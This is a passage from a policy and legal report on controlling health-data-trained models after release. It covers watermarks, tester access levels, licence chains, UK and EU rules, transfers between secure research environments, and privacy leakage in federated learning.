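How much of a mark survives depends on how the operator added it and how long the recipient trains the model. Before relying on a mark, the operator should fine-tune a marked copy on other records and count how many of the mark's answers the model still gives. This test shows roughly how well the mark survives ordinary fine-tuning, but not whether it would survive a thief's attempt to erase it. A missing mark therefore doesn't prove that a model is unrelated to the marked one.

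Watermarking also conflicts with the output check, because a watermark made from secret questions is the kind of planted behaviour that staff look for in the training code. It is safest for the operator to add the watermark after approving the researchers' model, and then repeat the accuracy and attack tests on the marked version. If the watermarking uses only invented patients, it does not weaken a differential privacy guarantee.

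DARE UK's guidance does not recommend watermarks as a standard control. It mentions the related idea of marking the training data so that staff could detect leaks through an exported model, but leaves this idea to future research.

### How AI developers give outside testers access

Companies that build the most advanced AI models face a similar problem when they invite outsiders to test the models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, because they want to keep the weights secret. Their arrangements include several options between a simple query page and a copy of the weights.

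Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access:

- At AL1, testers send queries and see the answers, with minimal information about the model.
- At AL2, they also receive limited access to the model's internal workings, such as log-probabilities or the activity of its artificial neurons, and substantial information about it.
- At AL3, they have full access to the internal workings, can fine-tune the model, and receive comprehensive information about it.

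Giving testers more access to a model generally makes tests more reliable, because attacks that use the model's internal state can find weaknesses that queries alone would miss. It also gives a dishonest tester more opportunity to steal or reconstruct the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting testers use some tools that rely on the internal state through a controlled interface, without giving them the weights directly. They also recommend using temporary accounts that expire automatically and limiting each tester's access to what their role requires.

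*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) compares six types of access with seven security risks, including theft of the model, stolen login details and access that continues after the work has ended. The Google-supported project drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Its severity ratings are therefore expert judgements rather than measured rates of failure, and they cover only models whose weights are not public.

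A secure data environment could use the same approach for a hosted health model. Doctors would see only a risk category, while an independent tester would receive exact probabilities, and perhaps access to the model's internal workings, for a few weeks. The tester could then look for leaks that the ordinary service might hide. Testers of health models need closer supervision because a successful test may reveal facts about real patients. It is safest for them to work inside the environment, where the operator can check what they take out.

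### Which controls work for each kind of release

In the table, we assume that researchers can use a model file transferred between environments but cannot take it out without permission. For an outside party, whether a control keeps working often depends on whether that party receives the file.

| Control | Public release | Transfer between environments | Release to an outside party |
|---|---|---|---|
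| Identity and address checks | Do not restrict people who have the file | The receiving operator runs them | Reliable in a hosted service; removable if the recipient has the file |
| Query limits and less precise answers | Users can remove them | Researchers may bypass them, but the operator checks their outputs | Useful in a hosted service against copying, but weak against an attack on one person |
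| Logs and alerts | None | The receiving operator can monitor use | Reliable in a hosted service; otherwise dependent on the recipient |
| Licence checks in software | Stop only users who leave them in place | Add little to the operator's own controls | Prevent mistakes and casual misuse |
| Encrypted weights | No use, because everyone needs the key | Protect the file while it is moving or in storage | Protect against theft of the file, but not against an administrator while the model runs |
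| Enclave with remote attestation | Unsuitable, because the operator must approve each computer | Can protect the weights from the receiving operator's staff | Stops most copying, but not every attack by someone who owns the hardware |
| Expiring keys | No use once anyone has the decrypted weights | Can end use on a set date | Can end use unless the recipient has already extracted the weights |
| Watermark | May identify the model, but not who misused it | Can show which environment's copy leaked | Can show which recipient's copy leaked, if the mark survives |

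## Contract terms that travel with the model

A hospital that holds a model file can bypass most technical controls, so the data controller also needs the hospital's contractual promise to use the model properly. A contract can forbid misuse that no software would detect, such as using a clinical risk score to set insurance premiums. But it normally binds only those who agreed to it, and a model may pass through several organisations the controller has never dealt with.

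### The documents, from data access to end use

The controller and the research organisation sign a **data sharing agreement** before anyone sees the records. NHS England's *Contract and agreements* describes two layers of contract. An organisation signs a single framework contract, which covers security, confidentiality, audits and the destruction of data. For each approved request, it then signs a separate data sharing agreement, which sets out the data, the purpose and the legal basis.

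Organisations that work inside NHS England's own secure data environment also accept its *Terms and conditions for the purchase and use of Secure Data Environment services*. Where the documents conflict, these service terms override both the data sharing agreement and the framework contract. A lawyer who adds a clause about models to the data sharing agreement therefore has to check that the service terms don't contradict it.

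**The researcher's declaration** binds individuals. Under NHS England's user agreement (2024), researchers agree to be personally bound each time they enter the environment, and to reimburse NHS England for losses their breaches cause. DARE UK would add promises about models to such declarations. Researchers would agree to follow the controls that the committees approved, cooperate with the operator's attack tests, check their own model for personal data, and report any they found.

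**The licence or transfer agreement** permits a recipient to hold and use the released model. It can pass responsibility for the model to the recipient or leave it with the original controller. At Dundee, HIC's *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE* advises the parties to agree wording at the contract stage that protects both the host and the researchers' intellectual property. In return, HIC promises to use the researchers' model only to check disclosure risk and security.

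**The end-user licence** binds whoever ends up using the model to make predictions. DARE UK's project drafted template clauses for these licences and for researchers' declarations, but in 2022 the clauses still needed more research and a lawyer's approval.

A later contract can incorporate an earlier document. DARE UK calls this a linked agreement. For example, a hospital's licence could refer to the purpose in the original ethics approval instead of restating it. This keeps the wording consistent from one contract to the next, as long as the hospital receives a copy of the approval.

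### What each term is for

DARE UK's recommended terms deal with different ways in which a recipient could go beyond what the controller approved:

- **Permitted purpose.** The recipient uses the model only for the purpose that the controller approved. This stops someone from turning a tool for planning care into one for screening job applicants.
- **No attacks.** The recipient does not try to extract personal data from the model.
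- **No transfer learning.** The recipient does not build a new model from this one, because the new model could leak the same patients' information.
- **Security measures.** The recipient protects the model from theft and unauthorised use.
- **Time limit.** The recipient stops using the model on a set date unless the controller gives fresh approval. This lets the controller reconsider the risk as attacks improve.
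- **Notice of new uses.** The researchers report changes, such as a company building the model into a commercial medical device.
- **Flow-down.** The recipient imposes the same duties on the next recipient.

The wording of the permitted purpose largely determines how useful the other terms are. DARE UK's example is "functions designed to protect members of the public", which could cover anything from hospital planning to policing. A narrower purpose would name the prediction, the patients and the decision, such as "to estimate adults' risk of emergency readmission within 30 days, in order to arrange follow-up care". A hospital manager could then tell whether a proposed use was allowed.

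The ban on attacks needs an exception for authorised security tests, because a hospital that suspects a leak would otherwise break its licence by investigating. The exception could require the hospital to tell the controller before testing and to report the results in confidence.

DARE UK is inconsistent about new uses of a model. In its summary, it asks researchers to tell the operator when the use changes, but in its detailed recommendation it asks them to submit new or revised approval documents. Its end-user clause requires the controller's consent before the change. Only the consent requirement lets the controller refuse, so a contract should state it explicitly.

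### A readmission model passes through three organisations

Suppose an NHS trust is the data controller for a set of hospital discharge records. In a secure data environment, university researchers train a model on the records to predict which patients will return as emergencies within 30 days. The trust approves the model's release to the university for use in arranging follow-up care. The university licenses the model to a software company, which sells it to a private hospital.

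| Document | Who makes the promise? | To whom? | What do they promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sharing agreement, with terms for release | The university | The NHS trust | To use the model only for follow-up care and impose the same terms on anyone it licenses |
| Researcher's declaration | Each researcher | The operator | To follow the approved controls and report new uses |
| Licence | The company | The university | To keep to the same purpose and impose the same terms on customers |
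| End-user licence | The hospital | The company | To use the model only for follow-up care and not to attack it |

The hospital then starts using the scores to turn away surgical patients who are likely to need expensive readmission. This breaks its promise to the company, but the trust has no contract with the hospital or the company. The trust's only contract is with the university, which may have done nothing wrong.

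DARE UK's proposal would let the trust act against the university anyway. Researchers would breach their own agreement if an end user failed to meet the required terms, and they might have to pay damages. The university could then pursue the company, and the company could pursue the hospital. This gives the university a strong reason to choose its licensees carefully. However, only the company can directly enforce the hospital's promise, and it may not want to sue a customer.

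Enforcement is harder if someone leaves a term out. If the company sells the model on its standard software contract, which doesn't limit use to a permitted purpose, the hospital breaches no contract by using the model for something else. The company is in breach for failing to pass the term on, and the trust can still complain to the university, but nobody has a contractual right to make the hospital stop. The same problem arises if the hospital gives a copy to a consultant whose contract does not mention the model.

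Time limits can also fail as the model moves along the chain. Suppose the trust's approval runs for three years from 1 January 2027, and each later licence also lasts three years:

1. The trust's approval ends on 31 December 2029.
2. The university licenses the company from 1 July 2027, so the company's licence ends on 30 June 2030, six months too late.
3. The company licenses the hospital from 1 January 2028, so the hospital's licence ends on 31 December 2030, a full year too late.

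Every licence in the chain should end on the same calendar date, however late it begins, and should end early if the controller withdraws approval. The parties need to start any renewal well before the end date, because a hospital that relies on the model cannot safely lose it overnight.

### How the controller can reach the hospital

The trust's difficulty comes from privity of contract, the rule that a contract gives rights and duties only to the parties who made it. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 relaxes part of this rule. An outsider can enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it, or if the term is meant to benefit them and the contract does not show that the parties intended otherwise.

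The contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description. The company's licence with the hospital could state that the NHS trust may enforce the clauses covering purpose, attacks, security and expiry. Adding "or any later controller of the training records" would be safer, since NHS organisations often merge. The trust could then take the hospital to court over those clauses as if it had signed the licence.

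The Act lets someone outside a contract enforce its terms, but it does not bind anyone who has not agreed to them. If the hospital passes the model to a consultant who has not agreed to any restrictions, the trust cannot rely on the hospital's licence to bring a claim against the consultant, even if the licence names the trust. Each new contract therefore has to include both the restrictions and the trust's right to enforce them.

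The trust should also write to the hospital to accept the benefit of the clauses. Until the trust does so or relies on the clauses, the company and the hospital can usually agree to remove them without its consent. Scotland has a separate Act, the Contract (Third Party Rights) (Scotland) Act 2017, so the contracts in a chain that runs from Dundee to London need to specify which law applies.

Lawyers routinely exclude third-party rights. Clause 28 of NHS England's service terms does so unless the contract expressly says otherwise. NHS England is a party to that contract and can still enforce it, but a GP practice that supplied some of the records could not. If the company copied that clause into its licence with the hospital, the trust could lose its direct claim.

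A second solution is a direct agreement between the controller and the final recipient. Sell2Wales' *Schedule 6 (Intellectual Property Rights)* (2025), a UK government template published on a Welsh procurement site, has a similar provision for suppliers' intellectual property. One way for a replacement supplier to qualify for a sub-licence is to sign a direct arrangement with the original supplier. In the readmission example, the hospital would sign a short agreement with the trust before the company delivered the model.

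A direct agreement takes more work than a third-party clause, but with one, the trust knows who has the model and has a signed copy of the hospital's promises. It suits a release to a few hospitals that will hold the model file. If hundreds of hospitals will only send queries to a hosted service, a third-party clause in the standard licence may be more practical.

### How the NHS passes terms down with data

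NHS bodies have long used flow-down clauses for patient data, and the same clauses could work for models. *Data sharing standard 10*, from NHS Digital (now part of NHS England), applies to organisations that want to sub-license NHS data. It was last edited in September 2021.

Applicants must supply their template sub-licence, explain how it passes on the controller's requirements, and describe how they will choose sub-licensees. A sub-licence cannot cover a wider territory than the main contract, and it ends automatically when the main contract does. The applicant is responsible for everything its sub-licensees do, and a breach of a sub-licence counts as a breach of the main contract. NHS Digital also requires the right to audit sub-licences, and applicants must give it a public-interest case strong enough to overcome a presumption against uses such as marketing and insurance.

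For the readmission model, these rules would keep the expiry dates aligned and make the university responsible for the hospital's conduct. Applicants must also record each sub-licence in a register within a month, so the trust could find out that the hospital had the model. But the standard does not require the hospital to make any promise directly to the trust.

HSJ Information (2024) is a commercial example of such a chain. The company supplies customers with data that it holds under an agreement between Wilmington Healthcare and NHS England. Its terms call for details of which data are required, who will use them, what they will do and how this will benefit health and social care. The terms also cover data derived from the NHS data sets, which could arguably include a trained model, but a controller that wants to cover models should name them in its terms.

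The most detailed of these agreements comes from Our Future Health, a British programme that collects volunteers' health data for research. Under Our Future Health's *Resource Terms & Conditions* (2025), a research institution that uses NHS data becomes a sub-licensee and accepts duties to NHS England as well as to the programme:

- It must not try to identify anyone, and may combine the data with other data only if the approved purpose or an NHS England director allows it.
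- It needs consent from both organisations before it transfers the sub-licence or subcontracts its duties.
- It must compensate both organisations for losses that result from unlawful use.
- It must let NHS England audit its contractors, and put that right into its contracts with them.
- When the sub-licence ends, it must destroy the data within 28 days and provide a certificate.

These terms name NHS England and give it specific benefits, so the 1999 Act could allow NHS England to enforce them directly, unless another clause prevents this.

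The terms are less clear about trained models. Institutions own their "findings", which include intellectual property and other information that arises from a study, and Our Future Health receives no licence to use them. A model could easily count as a finding. But the terms also treat manipulated NHS data as NHS data, and a model that had memorised patients' records might count as that. The institution would then have to destroy the model within 28 days of the sub-licence ending. Any agreement to release a model should specify whether it is a finding or NHS data.

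Under NHS England's service terms, researchers may use its data to develop AI only if their data sharing agreement explicitly authorises it. Researchers must also publish the code, methods and algorithms behind their outputs within 12 months, under the MIT No Attribution licence, which lets anyone use the code for any purpose.

Requiring researchers to license their code and algorithms without limiting use to a permitted purpose promotes reproducible research, but it could cause a problem if NHS England ever released a model as an exception to its usual rules. If the model's weights counted as part of the code or algorithm, the researchers would have to license them on the same terms. The release agreement would need to exclude the weights from this requirement.

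### American rules for models trained on restricted data

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) avoids the problem of later recipients by prohibiting researchers from sharing certain models, or their parameters, outside the approved project. The rule, set out in its 2025 notice NOT-OD-25-081, covers generative models, which produce new text, images or data, trained on genomic data that require approval to use. Researchers also may not keep such a model after the project ends.

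The NIH rule is simple, but it depends on the type of model. It prevents researchers from sharing a generative model, even one that has passed every attack test. A support vector machine that only produces a readmission risk score is not generative, although it contains patients' records.

PhysioNet, a research data platform run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, allows sharing on stricter terms. It distributes MIMIC, a collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital, to researchers who have completed training and signed a data use agreement. PhysioNet advises in its guidance that they should treat any model trained on MIMIC as sensitive and should share it through PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the original data.

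This solves the privity problem because each new user signs an agreement with PhysioNet and doesn't depend on a licence from the previous user. The disadvantage is that the model remains a research resource, so the software company in the readmission example could not build it into a product and sell it to hospitals that had not signed.

Stanford University applies similar restrictions to CLMBR-T-base, a model trained on the de-identified records of about 2.57 million patients. Researchers can download the weights from the website Hugging Face, but must first request access and accept terms that limit them to non-commercial research. Stanford therefore has a direct agreement with each approved user, but relies on them not to share the file. If an approved user posted a copy elsewhere, other people could download it without agreeing to the terms.

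### Whether a public licence binds anyone

Every public release has the same weakness. DARE UK notes that a standard open-source licence such as the MIT licence would need extra clauses to forbid attacks and unapproved uses. It suggests adding them through a linked agreement or a "dual licence".

The MIT licence lets people use software "without restriction", so a linked agreement that forbids certain uses would contradict it. A dual licence usually lets the user choose between two sets of terms, so someone planning to misuse the model would choose the MIT licence. A publisher who wants restrictions should use a licence that contains them from the start.

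A Responsible AI License (RAIL) lists forbidden uses and requires anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, to include the same list. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2022), Danish Contractor and colleagues argued that developers could use these licences to restrict harmful uses before legislation did.

The standard lists of prohibited uses would need changes for health models. The list released with the image generator Stable Diffusion forbids using the model to give medical advice or interpret medical results, which might rule out the intended use of a model trained on patient records. A controller would need to replace that term with one stating the permitted purpose and add a ban on privacy attacks.

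A RAIL licence can bind a downloader in two ways. The downloader may have made a contract by accepting the licence terms, for example by ticking a box. The publisher may also own a right, such as copyright, that makes it unlawful to copy the model without permission. Such a right matters more after a public release, because it could apply to people who never accepted the terms.

Lawyers distinguish between a licence condition and a promise. If compliance is a condition of the licence, someone who breaks the terms has no permission to copy the model and may infringe copyright. If the licence contains only a promise to comply, the publisher can sue only someone who made that promise, for breach of contract. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court treated the terms of an open-source licence as conditions.

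A license condition is useful only if the publisher holds a right it can refuse to license. If nobody owns copyright in the weights, someone who has no contract with the publisher needs no permission to copy them, and calling a term a condition doesn't change that.

### Doubts about copyright in weights

Copyright usually protects works created by a person. Researchers write the training code, which copyright can protect, but an algorithm sets the weights. A developer might reply that people chose the data, the model's structure and the training settings, but a critic would answer that those choices do not determine the value of any particular weight.

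In March 2025 a US appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work must have a human author to qualify for copyright. The case concerned an image that its owner said an AI system had made on its own, so the court did not decide the status of model weights. The ruling still makes a claim to own weights harder to sustain in the United States. UK law protects some computer-generated works that have no human author, but it is uncertain whether a file of weights would qualify.

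Two European decisions from November 2025 addressed whether model weights contain copies of the works used to train them. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its weights did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. A Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised. Neither case established that a developer owns the weights or can enforce restrictions on their use.

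Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley make the broadest case against these licences in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). Their argument runs as follows:

1. Model weights and outputs are mostly not protected by copyright, so there may be nothing to license.
2. Without copyright, the developer has to rely on contract or on other laws, such as those against computer hacking.
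3. US copyright law can override contract claims that try to create a similar right under state law, and the other laws offer only limited help.
4. Courts may therefore refuse to enforce many of the terms.

They also point out that people regularly break AI companies' terms, yet when they wrote, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction. They see some benefit in weak enforcement, because broad terms can discourage honest research and competition. They would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI are harmful.

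The argument is strong against a licence file posted with a public download but weaker against the agreements in the readmission example, for three reasons. First, the university, company and hospital have each signed a contract, so there is little doubt they accepted the terms. Second, the restrictions protect patients who had no part in the deal, whereas many of the terms that Henderson and Lemley criticise protect a company from competitors. Third, the argument's third step depends on US law.

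European law has allowed contracts to limit the use of material that nobody owns. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), a price comparison site took flight data from Ryanair's website after accepting terms that prohibited this. The Court of Justice of the EU held that if neither copyright nor the special right in databases protected the data, EU database law would not prevent Ryanair from restricting their use by contract, though national law might. By analogy, an NHS trust could hold a university to its promises about a model even if the weights had no copyright protection.

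That reasoning does not help against someone who never agreed to the terms. DARE UK notes that hacking is already illegal under the Computer Misuse Act, but the Act covers unauthorised access to computers. Someone who runs a membership inference attack on a downloaded model on their own laptop may not have accessed anything without authority. A duty of confidence could bind a person who knows that a model was leaked in breach of an agreement, but it would be difficult to apply to a model that its owner chose to publish.

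When a model is released publicly, the most dependable contractual promise is the publisher's. Before publication, the trust can require the university to complete the attack tests, publish only the approved version and attach the agreed licence, and it can enforce those terms because the university signed them. The licence may still discourage companies and hospitals that care about their reputation from breaking its terms, but the trust should approve publication only if it would accept the risk of people ignoring the licence.

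## Moving a model from one secure environment to another

A public licence will not stop someone who ignores it, so a data controller may prefer to send a model only to a second secure data environment. There, the operator decides who can use the model and checks whatever they take out.

Researchers often want to move a model to another secure environment to test it on other patients. Suppose a team trains a model in Wales to predict which heart patients will need emergency care, and wants to test it on Scottish records in Dundee. Only the accuracy figures need to leave Dundee, and the operator can delete the model after the test. If the model does badly, the team may want to fine-tune it on the Scottish records. Other teams want to train one model on several sites' records from the start, without gathering the records in one place.

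Hotchkiss and colleagues at Dementias Platform UK have developed links between environments for testing and fine-tuning models. According to OneLondon's *OLHDS Involvement Update 2526* (2026), London's environment is working with others in England on OncoLlama, an AI tool for exploring how researchers and planners could make better use of clinical notes about cancer.

### How a move works

HIC Services publishes procedures for models that leave its Dundee environment and for models that enter it. If the Welsh operator followed the same exit procedure, the move would go as follows:

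1. When the project starts, the researchers tell both operators that they plan to move a model. Dundee may ask them to complete a form about it. If they change their methods later, Dundee may have to reassess the project and charge more.
2. The Welsh operator carries out an exit check. Staff attack the model, confirm that the researchers understand the risks and have signed a current user agreement, and check how the team pseudonymised the training data.
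3. The Welsh operator encrypts the file and calculates a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It is safest to send the file straight to Dundee, so that the researchers never hold a copy.
4. Dundee carries out an entry check, which covers the licence, malware and the training data.
5. Dundee places the model in the project's workspace. The researchers can run it on Scottish records there, but need approval to take out any results.

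The licence has to cover what the team plans to do in Dundee. Researchers who expect to take the model out again should check the exit rules at this stage, because a licence that allows testing may not allow a later release.

Staff scan models for malware because some common model formats can run hidden commands when someone opens the file. An attacker could use an infected model to attack the environment from the inside.

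Dundee also requires evidence that the developers trained the model only on data that Dundee may lawfully host, and may ask for proof that no data remain embedded in it. Otherwise, Dundee could hold Welsh patients' records without permission. The Welsh team could show its approvals and test results, but few developers could account for everything in a language model trained on text from across the web.

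Dundee reserves the right to refuse to let a model in or out. UK LLC currently refuses all incoming models, while Genomics England may admit one but would not let it out again. A team that fine-tuned its model at Genomics England would therefore have to leave the improved version there.

### The case for lighter checks

Unlike a public release, moving the Welsh model to Dundee would let only approved researchers query it. The operator would keep logs, check anything the researchers took out and be able to delete the model. These protections might justify sending Dundee a model that was too vulnerable to publish.

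They do not justify skipping the search for patients' records inside the file. Under the Department of Health and Social Care's *Data access policy update* (2023), sharing patient-level data between NHS environments in England is an exception that needs a legal basis and a decision in each case. Moving a support vector machine that stores patients' rows would share those data, even if the researchers called it something else.

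The destination's exit check is good at stopping researchers from copying the model but offers little protection against an attack inside the environment. A researcher who uses membership inference on a politician learns a single fact, which she can remember without exporting anything. Eastern England SDE (2026) accepts the risk of screenshots because the data is anonymised before researchers see it. That reasoning may not hold for a model trained elsewhere, which could reveal information about people whose records Eastern England never handled.

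Logs may also miss the attack. In *D7.4 Technical specification for Health Data Access Bodies*, Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues (2026) recommend recording who signs in and what they transfer, but oppose recording everything they do in between. They argue that detailed logs invade researchers' privacy, cost too much and can miss what a graphical program does in memory. An environment that followed this advice might have no record of 20 suspicious queries about one patient.

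The controller depends mainly on the destination's vetting and training of researchers to protect against this kind of attack. An operator that receives a vulnerable model could add protection by hosting it as a query service inside the environment.

### Whether two environments are equivalent

The case for lighter checks also depends on the destination being about as secure as the source. In the UK, a controller could look for evidence of this in the SATRE specification or in official accreditation.

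SATRE, the Standard Architecture for Trusted Research Environments, lists what an environment should have and do. According to Li and Cole's *SATRE*, the first version had 160 statements, 75 of them mandatory, and operators scored themselves 0, 1 or 2 on each. The current SATRE text requires a documented policy for outputs that staff cannot check by hand, such as binary files. An operator can comply by testing each model or by refusing to release any, so compliance does not show that the operator knows how to test a model.

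The individual scores are more informative. In its July 2026 assessment, Eastern England SDE gives itself 2 for its export process, in which two people check each output. It gives itself 1 for its policy on files that staff cannot check by hand, and says it is still developing this work. It gives itself 0 for rehearsing its response to a security incident; it has planned a rehearsal but not yet held one. A controller could use these answers to decide what to ask before sending a model, although they are the operator's own judgements.

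Version 2.0 adds requirements for federations, which are groups of environments that work together. Operators and others drafted these requirements in community workshops, according to DARE UK's *SATRE 2.0 is here*. Members of a federation must agree on what counts as a safe output, both for exchanges between environments and for release to the outside world. If they assess risk differently, they must establish that their approaches are equivalent. They must also open their compliance records to audit and tell each other about incidents that affect other members.

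These rules come close to what is needed for transferring models, but they leave members to choose the tests. SATRE also envisages that one environment might recognise another's approval of an output, which could be dangerous when the output is a model. The Welsh operator might approve a vulnerable model for transfer because it trusts Dundee's controls. If Dundee then treated that approval as permission to publish, the model would reach the public without anyone having judged it safe for public release. Each approval should therefore name the destination it covers.

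Accreditation would give controllers an outside opinion of an environment. In 2023 the Department of Health and Social Care promised that every environment in the NHS research network would be accredited by spring 2025, under a framework designed with the UK Statistics Authority. NHS England's own environment missed that date. Stotles' contract notice, *SDE Accreditation Readiness Audit*, records that NHS England hired the University of the West of England to check whether the environment was ready for accreditation planned for 2026.

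The environments differ in how far they have developed. NHS England's *SDE operational readiness report, Q4 2025/26* describes a summer 2025 review of all 12 in the network, which found that the technical platforms worked, but readiness varied and governance was still evolving. NHS England's *Appendix 1* (2026) includes a category for environments that had not progressed sufficiently after three years of support. Membership of the network is therefore poor evidence that two environments protect a model equally well.

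Our Future Health has appointed an independent security company, Dionach, to assess outside environments that apply for accreditation, according to its *Accreditation process for trusted research environments open for applications*. Without waiting for a national scheme, a controller could ask for a similar assessment before sending a model and add questions about model testing.

### What the destination needs to know

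Dundee can enforce the Welsh controller's conditions only if someone tells it what they are. Suppose the controller approved the model for heart research until the end of 2029 and prohibited fine-tuning. If the researchers send only the weights, Dundee's staff have no reason to stop them from fine-tuning the model or keeping it until 2035.

The *White Paper on Advancing Trusted Research Environments for Healthcare AI*, which compares Swedish and Finnish approaches, describes agreements that set out partners' rights and duties when models, code or data move between them. For a model, the agreement should come with a technical record that gives:

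- the permitted purpose, the end date and any ban on fine-tuning;
- the file's checksum, so that both operators can confirm which version they approved;
- the attacks that staff ran, the results and any value of ε;
- whom to contact about a new weakness or a request to take the model out.

The Welsh operator also needs to keep a record of where it sent the model, so that it can warn Dundee if researchers discover a new attack in 2028.

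### The second exit

Suppose the team now asks to take the model out of Dundee and give it to a hospital. Dundee's staff would be responsible for the exit check, but they cannot repeat the worst-case attack because it requires the Welsh training records. An attack using an imitation of the model trained on Scottish records would be a weaker test.

Borrowing the Welsh training records would not be enough either. Staff would need to compare them with records of similar people who were not in the training data, and Scottish patients are a poor substitute. The model might be more confident about Welsh patients because Welsh hospitals record blood pressure differently. The attack would then only distinguish Welsh patients from Scottish ones, but staff could mistake this for detecting who was in the training data.

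It is better for Dundee to write a new attack and ask the Welsh operator to run it on the training and withheld records and return only the results. This works if the operator has kept the records and a copy of the model. Otherwise, Dundee has to rely on the original test report, which may be years old.

Fine-tuning makes the exit harder, because the model may then reveal information about patients in both countries. Dundee can test the new version on Scottish records but not on Welsh ones. It would have to send the model back to Wales for that test, and this second transfer would need its own exit check to protect the Scottish patients. The hospital should receive the model only if both operators approve it.

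Differential privacy would simplify part of this, because a guarantee for Welsh patients still holds after the team fine-tunes the model on Scottish records. Scottish patients have no such guarantee unless that fine-tuning also uses differential privacy.

### Federated learning as repeated moves

In federated learning, several sites train one model together while each keeps its own records. A coordinator sends every site the same starting weights. Each site trains the model on its own patients and returns the new weights. The coordinator then averages them, usually giving larger sites more influence:

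w = (n₁/N) w₁ + (n₂/N) w₂ + … + (n_K/N) w_K.

Here w_k is the set of weights from site k, n_k is its number of patients and N is the total across all K sites. The coordinator sends out the average and the process begins again.

In each round, every site sends out a partly trained model. With three sites and 100 rounds, 300 sets of weights leave the environments where they were trained. Staff could not run a full exit check on each one, so the operators have to approve the software and the coordinator in advance.

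The weights can reveal a patient even when each set reflects thousands of people. Take a logistic regression that predicts whether patients will die. Let y be 1 for a patient who died and 0 for one who survived, and let p be the model's current estimate of that patient's risk. In the simplest form of training, one step at a site with n patients changes the weight for a particular diagnosis by

Δw = (η/n) × the sum of (y − p) over all patients with that diagnosis,

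where η is the size of the training step. If only one patient at the site has the diagnosis, the sum has only one term. Since p always lies between 0 and 1, Δw is positive if the patient died and negative if the patient survived.

With 10,000 patients, η = 1 and p = 0.2, the weight rises by 0.00008 if the patient died and falls by 0.00002 if the patient survived. The coordinator can calculate the change by subtracting the weights it sent from those it received. If it knows who at that site has the rare diagnosis, it learns whether that patient died. Output checkers would have suppressed the same fact in a table because it is a count of one.

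Cryptography can hide each site's contribution and show the coordinator only the total. That would not help here if no other site has a patient with the diagnosis, because the total would have the same sign.

Larger models can leak much more. In 2019 Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han showed that an attacker could reconstruct images and text from the updates a neural network produces while training on them. Their attack worked on small batches of examples, and updates that combine many patients' data are harder to reverse. But a site cannot assume an update is anonymous just because it contains no records.

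Lehväslaiho and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their advice to European health authorities. They distinguish federated learning from federated analysis, in which each site returns only anonymous results, such as totals. Because nobody can fully guarantee that the updates in federated learning are anonymous, they would keep the updates within a network of trusted environments. One environment would coordinate the training, and researchers would have to log in to an environment to start the training or export the results.

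The operators could also require differential privacy, but the privacy loss grows with every training round. By simple addition, 100 rounds with an ε of 0.1 each could bring the total to 10, and a guarantee that weak rules out almost no attacks. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but the operators still need to set a limit before training starts.

DARE UK recommends testing the final federated model for vulnerability. Every site has to take part before release, because only that site can run the worst-case attack on its own patients. The sites also need to report their results separately, and one site's failure should be enough to stop the release. If three sites have 5,000, 4,800 and 200 patients, and an attack identifies 20 people, all at the smallest site, it has identified 0.2% of all the patients but 10% of those at that site.

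### The European Health Data Space

Regulation (EU) 2025/327 creates the European Health Data Space, which governs the use of electronic health records in patients' care and in research. Each EU country will have a health data access body to decide who may use records for research. Approved researchers receive a permit and work in a "secure processing environment", the Regulation's term for a secure data environment.

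The Regulation came into force in March 2025 and generally applies from 26 March 2027, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327*. Most of the rules on research apply from 26 March 2029, and those for some kinds of data, including genomes, apply from March 2031.

Article 73 limits access to the people named in the permit. It also requires operators to keep logs for at least a year and to undergo regular audits. Researchers may download only non-personal data, including anonymised statistics, and the access body must review what they ask to take out.

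The article does not mention trained models. The most specific guidance comes from TEHDAS2, an EU-funded project helping countries prepare for the new system. In its specification, Lehväslaiho and colleagues describe a researcher retrieving a trained model after the access body has assessed the privacy risk and approved the model's disclosure. The specification is non-binding expert advice.

Together, the article and the specification suggest that a model may leave the secure environment only if it is anonymous and so no longer personal data. This would be stricter than British practice in one respect, because under Article 73 a contract would not make up for a lack of anonymity. A British controller could release a model with some remaining risk to a hospital that signed a suitable agreement.

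A model that researchers cannot download might still move to another environment. The specification requires environments to be able to exchange sensitive data, within the limits of the permit. For federated learning, it assumes that a single permit covers all the data and that the relevant access bodies have approved it.

Access bodies may struggle to decide whether a model is anonymous. Lehväslaiho and colleagues warn that checking results ranges from straightforward to impossible, and that a thorough review would require experts in every field of health research. They suggest training researchers to anonymise their own results, giving them automated feedback, and storing everything they export for later review, but that review would come too late for a model that had already been published.

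A separate TEHDAS2 guideline gives the access body the final decision on exports, according to TEHDAS2's overview. It also acknowledges that countries still need common privacy criteria. Until then, an access body in Finland might approve a model that one in France would refuse. The Commission can make the requirements more uniform through binding technical rules under Article 73.

Researchers must also keep to the permit, give nobody else access to the data and make no attempt to re-identify anyone. They must publish their results in anonymous form within 18 months of finishing the work. If they discover something important to a patient's health, they must tell the access body, which passes the information on so that the patient can learn of it.

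An access body can revoke the permit of a researcher or organisation that breaks the rules, and can exclude them from the system for up to five years. Under Article 64, it can also impose fines of up to €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches such as using data outside the terms of the permit. The maximum rises to €20 million or 4% for taking personal data out of an environment or trying to re-identify people. Someone who exported a model containing patients' records could face the higher maximum.

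The Commission is also planning an IT tool for access bodies to share information about enforcement. With it, an access body in one country could find out that another body had already excluded an applicant. The tool appears in a draft that the Commission issued for comment on 1 September 2026, which Europalov summarises in *(Under forberedelse) Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU* (2026).

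## Who is responsible once the model has left

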